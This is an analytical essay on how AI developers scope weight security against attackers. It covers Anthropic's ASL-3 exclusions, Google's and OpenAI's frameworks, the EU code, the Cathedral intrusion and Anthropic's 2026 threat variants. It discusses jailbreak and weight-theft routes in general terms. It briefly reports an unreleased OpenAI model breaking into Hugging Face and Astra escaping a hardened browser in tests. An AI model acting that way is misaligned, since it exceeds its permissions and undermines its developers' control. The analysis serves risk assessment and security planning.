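A total such as 0.00551 comes from guesses, although it looks like a measurement. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised an official US assessment for using "models with fidelity far exceeding existing data". It also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. Attackers can respond to defences, so m may change after a planner acts on the estimate. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox,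 2008) argued that flaws in that older formula could lead governments to spend their defence budgets poorly.

The difficulty remains in the newer work. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI model and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimates and gave somewhat lower central figures, 0.1 percent without the model and 0.6 percent with it. But they had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers towards Righetti's. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

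Murray, Barrett and colleagues reply that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word such as "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and none appears, the modellers know they need to revise it. This argument is good when applied to frequent crimes with measurable losses. It is much weaker for an attack expected once in thousands of years, because the planner would learn almost nothing from a decade without one.

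For rare attacks, the better reason to use numbers is that planners still have to guess without them. Treating a stolen model as released to everyone in effect sets every exposure to 1, and calling it secure sets them all close to zero. Writing the inputs down lets other people see which ones they disagree with.

The planner can then round the totals heavily and check how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. In the known-weapon case, the full-release estimate is at least ten times the separate estimate unless lone actors' exposure is above about 11 percent or the chance of onward transfer is above about 9 percent. The planner therefore needs to know whether the chance of transfer is closer to 1 percent or 20 percent, but not whether it is 4 or 5 percent. In the large-programme case, even if the uplift for criminals and lone actors were ten times higher, the separate estimate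 would still be only about 7 percent below the full-release estimate.

Comparisons of this kind can also stay accurate when the totals are wrong. If poor testing made the uplift estimate for every class ten times too low, both totals would be ten times too low, but full release would still be 79 times worse in the known-weapon case. An error that affected only one class would change the ratio. A planner should therefore look hardest for mistakes about a single class, such as a wrong belief about what states want.

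## Anthropic's 2025 security standard, which left out most state attackers and some insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic promised to protect the weights of its new model, Claude Opus 4, from some classes of attacker and openly excluded others from that promise. One of its published reasons concerned only states. Anthropic believed the model would add little to the harm a state could already do.

Anthropic made the promise under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a deployment standard against misuse through the company's own service and a security standard against theft of the weights. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, and ASL-3 security should leave the company "highly protected" against most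 attempts to steal the weights.

A model needs both ASL-3 standards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also needs ASL-3 security if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and the company could not rule out that it needed this protection. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. It also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the policy expected.

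### Who was in scope

| Attacker | In scope for ASL-3 security? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
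| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No |
| Employees who have access to systems that process weights, or can request it | No |
| Employees working for a state | No |

In RAND's terms, the standard covers roughly OC1 to OC3 and leaves out OC4 and OC5. It is narrower than SL3 in that SL3 also covers insiders. Because the standard treats targeted and untargeted state programmes differently, the same intelligence agency is in scope when it scans the whole internet for weak servers but out of scope once it designs an attack on Anthropic.

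Anthropic left out targeted state operations because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the states' ability to do harm. That is a claim about uplift (u in the worked estimate's formula), not exposure (e). Anthropic did not say that these operations would fail, and it could accept that a state might well get the model if the state would gain almost nothing from it.

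For weapons, this is plausible. The threshold compares what people without specialist knowledge, given funding and up to a year, could achieve using the full model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. A state weapons laboratory already has specialists. The policy also sets a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for those models, which would bring states back into consideration.

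Anthropic's stated reason for excluding states covers only what the state itself would do with the model. It leaves out the risk of the model spreading from the state to others, which accounted for almost all the harm from state theft in the known-weapon example. The reason is good only if a stolen copy would probably stay with the thief for as long as it mattered.

The reason also applies better to weapons than to AI research, because a model that can do a junior researcher's job could be very valuable to a state whose own laboratories are behind. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic argued instead that the danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't generally depend on anyone stealing the weights.

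### The change eight days before release

Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that day, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. An insider counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

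The company argues in its changelog that a weapons catastrophe of the relevant kind would involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They would be more likely to get access through a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. The company adds that employees do not significantly affect the risk because relatively few might be able to steal the weights.

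The comparison with jailbreaks is weaker than it looks. Anthropic also wrote that stolen weights would give an attacker "persistent and unfettered access", and that a weapons project needs such access because it involves long exchanges with the model over a long period. The company aimed to strengthen its defences against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, but it could not do this for a stolen copy. A jailbreak may reach more people at first, but if the thief published the weights, anyone could obtain and keep them.

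The day after the release, an outside AI safety researcher accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. The researcher's main complaint was that nobody outside the company could tell how large the change was, because Anthropic hadn't explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one. If the phrase covered every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, a high proportion of the technical staff might have such access.

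One of the new controls makes the definition look broad. Under Anthropic's two-party rule, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. Read literally, the footnote puts everyone eligible to request such access out of scope.

But the control still gave some protection against insiders who were out of scope, since a dishonest engineer would need to deceive or recruit a colleague. When Anthropic announced the release, it said it still had to improve its protection against more sophisticated insider threats. On 14 May, the company gave up its claim to be highly protected against such insiders.

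The researcher thought the exclusion would also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them the employee's access. A company that cannot stop a dishonest engineer may therefore struggle to stop a gang using an engineer's stolen account. Two-party approval helps against both, though less if the gang can take over a second account. The exclusion also removes an informal check, because staff who know the systems can no longer judge compliance by asking themselves how easily they could take the weights.

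The timing made the researcher suspect that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change. The researcher did not claim to know this, and suggested innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up. The researcher also accepted that the new standard was defensible for weapons, and that other companies had made weaker commitments. The stronger objection concerned automated research. ASL-3 security has to be sufficient for every model up to the next threshold, which Anthropic had set at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and models just below that threshold would be very valuable to steal.

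### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

A second dispute began in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. Another outside critic argued that the company was probably breaking its own policy:

1. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and had made no exception for the companies that host its models.
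2. Those companies run copies of Claude in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by having access logs altered.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights.

The critic did not think such a theft was likely. The critic guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. An opponent replied that getting caught would mean criminal charges and a loss of market value far greater than any gain. The critic answered that Anthropic had promised protection against a whole class of attacker, not just those with a good reason to attack.

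Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for partners, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Anthropic had already said that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats, separate approval for access, and audit logs. This requirement gives outsiders no way to check whether partners have met it.

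Another Anthropic employee answered instead that the scenario was out of scope, because "insider" naturally includes people at partner companies who have authorised access. The employee argued that defending against such people is hard in the same way wherever they work, and that the company already has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. At this level of capability, the employee was concerned about terrorism by individuals or small groups, and thought a theft by a cloud executive would add little to that risk.

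The critic thought this reading of the word was too broad. The policy uses the phrase "internal employees" and covers outside environments under a separate heading. The critic estimated that the broad reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people out of scope, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

Headcount matters because Anthropic's argument relied on the number of capable employees being small. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights each year, independently of the others. The chance of a theft is then about 0.075 percent a year with 75 such people and about 2.5 percent with 2,500.

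The employee replied that people outside Anthropic would be a minority of the group, and that "sophisticated" was meant to describe people with authorised access to the weights themselves, but did not know why the footnote referred instead to systems that process weights. On this narrower reading, a data centre worker who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights is an in-scope attacker. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners.

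This made the scope clearer but didn't settle whether someone with physical access but no permission could get the weights out. One participant cited Amazon's Nitro hardware, which Amazon designed so that its own staff can't read customers' data, and an outside review that found no gaps in it. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. The critic also noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attack, and took it to imply that current ones fell short.

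The two sides did not settle this, and the details that could settle it are confidential. They also did not establish who at the cloud companies has authorised access. The employee promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic replaced the policy in 2026.

The employee seems to have the stronger argument about misuse risk. A cloud company that stole Claude would want a commercial advantage, not a biological weapon, so the number of attempts, m, is close to zero and high exposure adds almost nothing directly to the risk. But the critic has the stronger argument about the policy's wording. Anthropic promised protection against corporate spies as a class, and a planner who relied on that promise would have had to guess whether it covered the corporations with the best access.

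### Resources and access cut across each other

Both disputes arose because the standard sorts attackers in two ways. "Organised cybercrime group" describes resources and aims, while "sophisticated insider" describes access, so one attack can involve both.

| Who is behind the theft | From outside | Through an employee without access to weight systems | Through an employee with that access |
|---|---|---|---|
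| An employee acting alone | Not applicable | In scope | Out of scope |
| A criminal or terrorist group | In scope | In scope | Unclear |
| A state that targets Anthropic | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

It is unclear whether the standard covers a gang that bribes an engineer who can reach the weights, since the gang is in scope and the engineer is not. This case is important because the gang gains access that a state might spend a year and millions of dollars trying to get from outside. Given RAND's scores for bribery, this is a plausible way for a weaker group to gain a state's reach.

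A planner can deal with this by estimating the outside and inside routes separately for each class. Suppose the 2 percent exposure of criminal groups in the earlier example covers only attacks from outside. Suppose also that these groups have a 20 percent chance of recruiting someone with access, and that half of such recruits would get the weights out. The inside route then has a 10 percent chance of working. If the two routes are independent, the groups' exposure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or about 12 percent. In the known-weapon case, this raises the total risk from 0.00007 to about 0.00012 a year, and criminal groups replace lone actors as the largest source of it.

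Insiders also link the risks from different classes of attacker. An engineer who wants money may sell to whoever pays, so a developer with weak controls on its staff is more exposed to criminals, rival companies and states at the same time. Adding up separate estimates for each buyer would treat one dishonest engineer as several unrelated risks.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, an intrusion by Cathedral, a security startup, tested some of Anthropic's outer defences. Cathedral makes AI tools for cyber attack and defence and sells them to the US military, according to Constantin (2026) in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*. Its four founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government body associated with Elon Musk.

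Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, described it as ordinary software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was working under a programme that invites outsiders to find and report flaws in Anthropic's systems.

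Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. It said Cathedral had reached some business contact details and basic account records, but not source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. These details come from the fullest account, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Washington Post*'s coverage.

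Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules, did not disclose everything it had done and exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice, and that its findings should be a warning to American companies. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He thought the problems were real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he said companies in general have trouble with outside software.

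The intrusion is only weak evidence about how secure the weights are. Cathedral's list of what it reached does not include them, and the ASL-3 standard covers the weights, not salary records. The days of failed attempts against Anthropic's own software are mildly reassuring, but RAND's OC3 attackers would have several months.

The business systems still matter for exposure, because what they hold could help with a later theft. Internal messages about models may contain research ideas worth stealing. Records of staff roles and pay would help a recruiter choose an engineer to approach, or help a gang impersonate a colleague convincingly. The intrusion is therefore a reason to raise the estimate for the inside route somewhat, for criminals as well as states. An unnamed US official quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) drew a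 conclusion only about China, that it might not be far behind a company founded months earlier.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It has found no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws, but such a search is less likely to detect an intelligence service than a careless intruder.

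## How Google, OpenAI and the EU code match security to attackers

Anthropic left targeted state attacks out of its 2025 standard because it believed states would gain little from the model. Google reached a similar decision, arguing that the people who would gain most from a model that helps with weapons have little skill at stealing models.

The argument appears in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of the safety policy for models from its laboratory Google DeepMind. Google sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, and recommends a security level for models that reach each one. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. For such a model, Google recommended a level in line with RAND's SL2, which should stop amateurs and most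 lone professionals. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a theft or leak of the weights could be highly damaging.
2. The people likely to gain most from the model have low to medium resources.
3. Those people are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as RAND's OC3 attackers, such as crime syndicates.
4. SL2 is therefore enough.

Google states the first three steps and implies the fourth by its choice of level. In the terms of the worked estimate, uplift is high where exposure is low. But the conclusion also depends on a premise Google doesn't state, that attackers who can steal the model would neither do much extra harm with it nor pass it on.

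Google reasons differently about cyberattacks. It accepts that a model that greatly helps hackers "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", whom SL2 would not stop. It recommended SL2 anyway, because automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage after a theft, and because stronger security would slow innovation. Its argument about weapons instead assumes that thieves will be too weak to get past SL2. If a capable thief leaked a model that helps with weapons, Google could not rely on defences to limit the damage, because it has already said that defences against some of those weapons are hard to build.

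| What the model can do | Level in September 2025 | Level in April 2026 | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help weaker actors with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2+ | Those who gain most are poor thieves |
| Greatly help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2 | 2+ | Defenders can adapt after a theft |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour | 2 | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can resist it |
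| Substantially speed up AI development | 3 | 3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, but would need more than the weights |
| Do the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far stronger models |

Google recommends SL3 or SL4 only for models that advance AI research. This fits its argument about weapons, because states and rival companies are the most likely to steal such a model and to benefit from it.

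Google recommends these levels as minimums for the whole industry and says its own security may often exceed them. The company follows the goals of RAND's levels but not RAND's detailed lists of measures. It also allows itself weaker security if other developers protect similar models no better. This argument from marginal risk means that a competitor's lax security could lower Google's own standard.

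### Four ways the argument could fail

The claim that weaker actors are bad at stealing models depends on the meaning of "medium resourced", which Google does not define. Figures Zhang collected mostly support the claim. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, still under RAND's $1 million ceiling for an OC3 operation. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A group with that much money could hire skilled hackers and might still gain a great deal from a model's help.

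Google's argument would fail if a thief passed the model on, even if all its stated premises were true. SL2 leaves a model exposed to crime syndicates as well as states, so more groups could be the first to leak it. In the known-weapon case from the worked estimate, suppose this weaker security raises the model's exposure to direct theft by criminal groups from 2 percent to 50 percent. Suppose also that a criminal group's copy has a 20 percent chance of reaching everyone, compared with 5 percent for a state's copy, because criminals often sell what they steal.

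The chance that criminals steal the model and then spread it is 0.50 × 0.20, or 10 percent. Lone actors' exposure becomes 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 15 percent. The total risk rises from 0.00034 successful attacks a year, when only the states' copy could spread, to about 0.001. Lone actors account for about three-quarters of the new total, even though their own ability to steal the model hasn't improved.

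AI could also make weak groups better at theft. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its new model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. In 2024, RAND's experts gave OC1 and OC2 attackers the lowest score for using a large stock of unknown flaws. That score would be too low for a weak group with unrestricted use of Astra.

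Such a group would have trouble getting unrestricted use because OpenAI limits the most advanced cyber functions to selected users. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief would still have to find the weights and copy them unnoticed, and the developer can use the same tools to find its own flaws first. Google's third premise may therefore still hold for most weak groups, but Google should recheck it whenever a much better hacking model becomes available, especially one with open weights.

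Finally, states may gain more from the model than Google's argument accounts for. Google's weapons threshold covers only help to low- and medium-resourced actors, and Google has no separate threshold for help to a government with a small weapons programme. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. Even if weaker actors gain most per attempt, a small state programme could still add more to the total risk.

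SL2 may not keep the model from such a government, because many foreign intelligence agencies can mount OC4 operations. In the large-programme case from the worked estimate, smaller states had an exposure of 0.05 and the total risk was 0.0030 a year. If weaker security raised their exposure to 0.5, the total risk would rise to 0.0075 a year.

### What Security Level 2+ changed

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, released on 17 April, raised the recommendation for all three kinds of misuse to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. Google's examples include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks on staff with sensitive access, test attacks that imitate well-resourced groups, and round-the-clock incident response.

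Google kept the old argument for not worrying about thieves at OC3 almost word for word, but the new measures are meant to stop roughly those thieves. Google does not explain the mismatch. It may have been thinking of thieves passing a stolen model to others, or of insiders, whom the original argument ignored. The new policy is safer because it relies less on the assumption that people who want weapons can't steal the model.

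Google's level 2+ covers about the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but Google treats level 3 as a further step. The measures it may add at level 3 include some that prevent one person from getting access alone and some that stop data from leaving. Both kinds matter a great deal against insiders, and Anthropic already had a measure of the first kind in 2025, its two-party rule. Google's examples at level 2+ depend more on vetting staff and detecting suspicious behaviour.

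Google also writes that its baseline controls already deal with "insider misuse". That passage concerns employees who use a model to cause harm while it stays on machines that Google controls. It doesn't contradict the new measures, because level 2+ concerns theft of the weights or tampering with them.

The new version does not extend the promise to states. Google still says that states may want a model that helps with cyberattacks, and still concludes that higher security is probably not worth the drawbacks. Its test attacks may imitate "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled and patient intruders, many of whom work for states, but this does not commit Google to stopping them.

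Version 3.1 also has a lower threshold for models that could contribute to "significant but not severe" harm from these weapons, but Google recommends no security level for it. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff criticises Google for not explaining the difference between significant and severe. A planner therefore cannot tell how dangerous a model could become before level 2+ applies. The reviewer welcomes the stronger security but says the policy still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

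### OpenAI says more about misusers than about thieves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of its main safety policy, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI describes the danger as an increase in terrorism by non-state actors. The framework also sets High thresholds for cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

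All three thresholds require the same security standard, which OpenAI says should protect against "external and internal adversaries". OpenAI lists practices such as layered defences, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and independent audits. A planner cannot turn this into an exposure profile, because OpenAI does not say whether the defences should stop a crime syndicate, a bribed engineer or an intelligence service. The single standard also leaves out a distinction that Google makes, since a model that speeds up AI research probably attracts richer thieves than one that helps a novice with a known weapon.

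*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argued that nobody could judge OpenAI's security from principles like these. The critic wanted the company to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done. The critic also asked for evidence, such as a statement that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed.

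OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the attackers it can't stop, which mostly deprives customers, regulators and outside researchers of information they need to estimate the risk. It does require internal threat models that cover both outsiders and insiders, and it may have good reasons to say less in public, since a list might encourage some of those attackers to try. But the strongest states probably know their own abilities better than any developer does, and Anthropic published its list without revealing how its defences work.

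OpenAI lists attackers hacking its own infrastructure among the possible results of a model that reaches its "Critical" cyber threshold, the one above High. A model that is good enough at hacking could therefore increase the exposure of every other model the company holds, a connection that Google's argument leaves out.

Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It strengthened the encryption and protection of its weights, restricted network access, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which attackers the stronger protection was meant to stop.

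Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Most of it dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was responding both to Astra's abilities and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which another of its unreleased models had carried out. OpenAI was still using the thresholds from version 2 when it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

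In that announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards had to prevent severe harm both from malicious people using Astra and from Astra taking unauthorised actions itself. Its safeguards against malicious users included refusals, filters, monitoring and tighter limits on high-risk accounts. None of these would restrain a thief with a private copy for long, so the weight protections announced in August are the main barrier to that kind of misuse. Astra is also the kind of model that Google expects states to want, so it matters whether OpenAI designed those protections to stop a gang or an intelligence service.

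### The EU code and the attackers a developer should expect

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's security commitment requires them to set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections are meant to stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders and other attackers the developers expect, and must take account of what their models can do now and may be able to do later.

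The EU code asks for more than OpenAI's phrase "external and internal adversaries" provides. It does not name states, so they count only as "other" expected attackers. A leading developer would find it hard to argue that it does not expect attacks from states, especially after writing, as Google did, that states may want its models. But a developer could read "expected" narrowly. The two groups that the code does name are close to the two that Google added at level 2+, so the code may have been one reason for Google's change.

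OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarises how the company meets the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. Its risk tiers again describe whom the model helps. For weapons, the second tier covers help to novices and the third covers help to experts. For cyber, the second tier covers help to small organisations. The framework also lists protections against theft of unreleased weights, including encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person.

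The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Many more groups could plan an attack of that smaller size, so anyone estimating risk with the lower threshold should expect more attempts each year and may need to give weaker attackers more weight.

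### How other developers describe attackers

Several developers say even less than OpenAI. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 developers as of April 2026 and collected every description of people who might misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described nobody in either field. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic gave one of the more precise descriptions, of a talented computer science undergraduate attacking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing power. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no descriptions.

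The survey covers misusers, so it is not a fair test of how well companies describe thieves. Even so, only Google considers in its entry whether the misusers who gain most could also steal the weights. Outsiders can at least find the gaps in Google's argument.

Zhang's remedy is the six-part attacker profile described earlier, with each attribute divided into four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
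|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into an existing service | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the weapon or attack | None that is relevant | Complete mastery and the ability to innovate |
| Organisation | One person or a very small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities that can operate for long periods |
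| Money | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time | Less than a day | More than six months |

These attributes would make a phrase such as "medium resourced" much easier to check. However, for someone seeking a biological weapon, they cover skill with AI and knowledge of biology but not skill at breaking into a company. To test Google's argument, a planner would need a second profile of the same person's ability to steal the model.

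Zhang gives the example of a radicalised microbiology graduate working alone, with access to a university laboratory, several months to prepare and less than $1,000 to spend. As a thief, this person would be at about OC1, as Google assumes. Even a public leak might not give them a working copy, because one advanced AI chip costs about $40,000 by Zhang's estimate, and its 80 gigabytes of memory could not hold a model that fills terabytes. The graduate would have to rent a group of such machines by the hour or find someone already running the stolen model for others. An estimate of onward transfer to lone actors should therefore include both the chance that the weights get out and the chance that someone then offers cheap access to them.

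## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, where theft enters the estimate for biological weapons

Company policies mostly set out what a developer will protect and against whom, and give little idea of how much risk remains. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy and committed to assessing the catastrophic risk from all its models together every three to six months. The first assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers four threats. These include individuals or small groups using a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and better-resourced teams using a model to develop a new one.

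Anthropic considers weight theft in its argument about known biological weapons. Its argument about new ones relied instead on the limits of the model's capabilities at the time.

### Eight ways to get help with a known weapon

Anthropic assumes that a person without expert training would need a model's guidance for weeks or months, so it worries more about a lasting way around the filters than about a trick that gets one answer past them. The company lists eight routes, which it calls threat variants.

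| Variant | How the misuser gets help | Anthropic's view in February |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | The likeliest route, but such jailbreaks are rare |
| 2 | Finds a private jailbreak | Plausible, but few exist and most make the model less capable |
| 3 | Gets a private jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely |
| 4 | Exploits a trusted customer's exemption from the filters | Unlikely, though not implausible |
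| 5 | Steals the weights | Very challenging for the majority of attackers |
| 6 | Uses an unrestricted copy that a thief has made widely available | Unlikely |
| 7 | Redacted | Redacted |
| 8 | Asks questions that seem harmless | Unlikely |

Anthropic had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available at most one day in every five to ten. As of February 2026, it knew of none since it strengthened its filters in May 2025, although it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones that testers found privately. Over a 60-day project, a jailbreak available one day in ten would give about six days of help, while a stolen copy of the model would work on all 60.

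In variant 5, the misuser also steals the weights. Anthropic believes that most attackers would find this difficult, but it excludes "sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing" from that claim. The exception for states weakens the argument only a little here, because the misusers Anthropic has in mind are individuals and groups with modest resources, who could not mount a state's operation. Google similarly reasons that the people who gain most from such a model are not good at stealing it.

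The exception for insiders is more awkward. An engineer with access to the weights who wanted to commit mass murder would be a lone actor with modest resources but also a very capable thief. There are probably few such people, if any, but the security claim doesn't cover them.

### When the thief is someone else

Anthropic thinks variant 6, onward transfer, is unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.

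The first reason is weak here because the thief in variant 6 can be anyone, including the states and insiders that Anthropic excludes from its security claim. With those thieves, the risk depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic could notice the copy and stop it.

Anthropic could probably notice if the thief ran the model as a public service, because that takes a lot of computing power and a cheap, unrestricted Claude would attract customers and attention. But if the thief posted the weights for anyone to download, noticing would not help much, since people who already had the file could keep it. Most lone actors would still need someone to run the model for them, so shutting down services that offered it would reduce the harm without ending it. Anthropic redacted part of its explanation of this variant and may have a better answer than the one it published.

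None of the seven published variants describes a private handover of the weights, though the redacted one might. If an intelligence service gave a copy to one extremist group, or a dishonest engineer sold it one, the case would fall between variants 5 and 6, because the group would not have stolen the weights and the model would not be widely available. This kind of transfer would also be the hardest for Anthropic to notice.

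For weak misusers, the indirect route could easily matter more than the direct one. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone actor has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights, that a state or an insider has a 20 percent chance, and that a copy stolen by a state or an insider has a 5 percent chance of then reaching everyone. The indirect route (variant 6) contributes 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent, ten times as much as the direct route (variant 5). Better defences against states could therefore remove most of the lone actor's exposure, which better defences against amateurs would hardly change.

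### Why Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic reached this rating by different arguments for different models. It thinks its weaker models would add little catastrophic risk even if people had full access to them. In the worked estimate, this means setting exposure, e, to 1 and relying on a small uplift, u.

For its stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable at the time, Anthropic could not rule out a large uplift. It relied instead on keeping exposure low for the people most likely to attempt an attack. Filters have to stop these people from misusing the hosted model, and security has to stop them from getting the weights. Theft by states hardly affects the rating because Anthropic does not count states among the misusers and thinks a stolen copy is unlikely to spread.

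The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to the assumption that a model adds little for well-resourced groups that could already make a known weapon. The objection is that making a task much easier matters even to a group that could manage it alone. This is fair, since the simple formula leaves out willingness to try, but it would change the estimate only if some of those groups were close to making an attempt.

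Anthropic did not publish a probability for any of the routes, so a reader can't tell how much of the remaining risk comes from theft, or how wrong the view of variant 6 would have to be to change the rating.

The company also said that the rating would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. That is a stronger claim than one about a single company, because a misuser needs only one copy from any developer. If five developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of losing a model that then spread, the chance of at least one loss would be about 4.9 percent.

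### What the uplift trial measured

Anthropic's best-known evidence on uplift comes from a controlled trial. Participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, and the other group could use both the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

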